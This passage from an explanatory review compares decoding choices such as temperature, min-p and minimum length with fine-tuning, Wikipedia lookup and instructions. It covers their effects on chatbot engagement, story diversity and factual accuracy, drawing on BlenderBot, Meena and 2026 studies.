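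That comparison is only suggestive, because the models and tasks differed. The story experiment also applied the temperature after removing unlikely tokens, whereas the usual min-p software applies it before, which lets more of them through.

None of these studies separately measured factual accuracy and engagement on the same outputs. Adiwardana and colleagues came close, because they told raters to mark factually wrong replies as not making sense. But raters gave confusing and irrelevant replies the same label, so the results don't show how many errors were factual.

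Ratings of casual conversation may also miss factual errors. Roller and colleagues could easily get BlenderBot to make such errors, but few appeared in the conversations that people rated. Those conversations began with "Hi!" and mostly stayed on light subjects such as hobbies and pets. A chatbot could therefore score well for engagement and still be unreliable on more demanding subjects.

### Length, training and instructions

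BlenderBot's results allow a rough comparison between decoding and other influences. The table shows how often people preferred each version to Meena, first as a partner for a long conversation and then as the speaker that sounded more human:

| Version | More engaging than Meena | More human than Meena |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters, full recipe | 75% | 65% |
| Without a minimum length | 50% | 46% |
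| Without conversational fine-tuning | 53% | 56% |
| With Wikipedia lookup | 61% | 59% |
| 90 million parameters | 61% | 59% |
| 9.4 billion parameters | 67% | 66% |

Removing the minimum length lowered engagingness by 25 percentage points, and removing the fine-tuning on conversations that displayed personality, knowledge and empathy lowered it by 22. Both effects were much larger than any difference Roller and colleagues found between beam search and sampling. The minimum length is also a decoding rule, but it works by making the chatbot write more and involves no randomness.

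The version with Wikipedia lookup was less engaging, although later experiments by Shuster and colleagues found that lookup greatly reduced false content. Roller and colleagues suggest that light conversation rarely needed the extra knowledge, and that the chatbot sometimes used it badly or when nobody had asked for it. So a feature meant to improve accuracy can reduce engagement even when the randomness of decoding stays the same.

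Training can also increase diversity more than temperature does. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) compared a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to write varied stories with one that lacked this training. The trained version produced more varied stories at a temperature of 0.8 than the other did at 1.2. Raising the temperature increased variety in both by a similar amount.

The effect of instructions is harder to judge because none of these experiments varied them alongside the decoding method. Instructions matter more now that developers can't adjust the temperature of the newest Gemini and Claude models. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) notes that both prompts and decoding can shift the balance between novelty and appropriateness. It recommends controlled studies that vary temperature, top-p, top-k and length penalties to find out how much of that trade-off comes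 from decoding and how much from the model.
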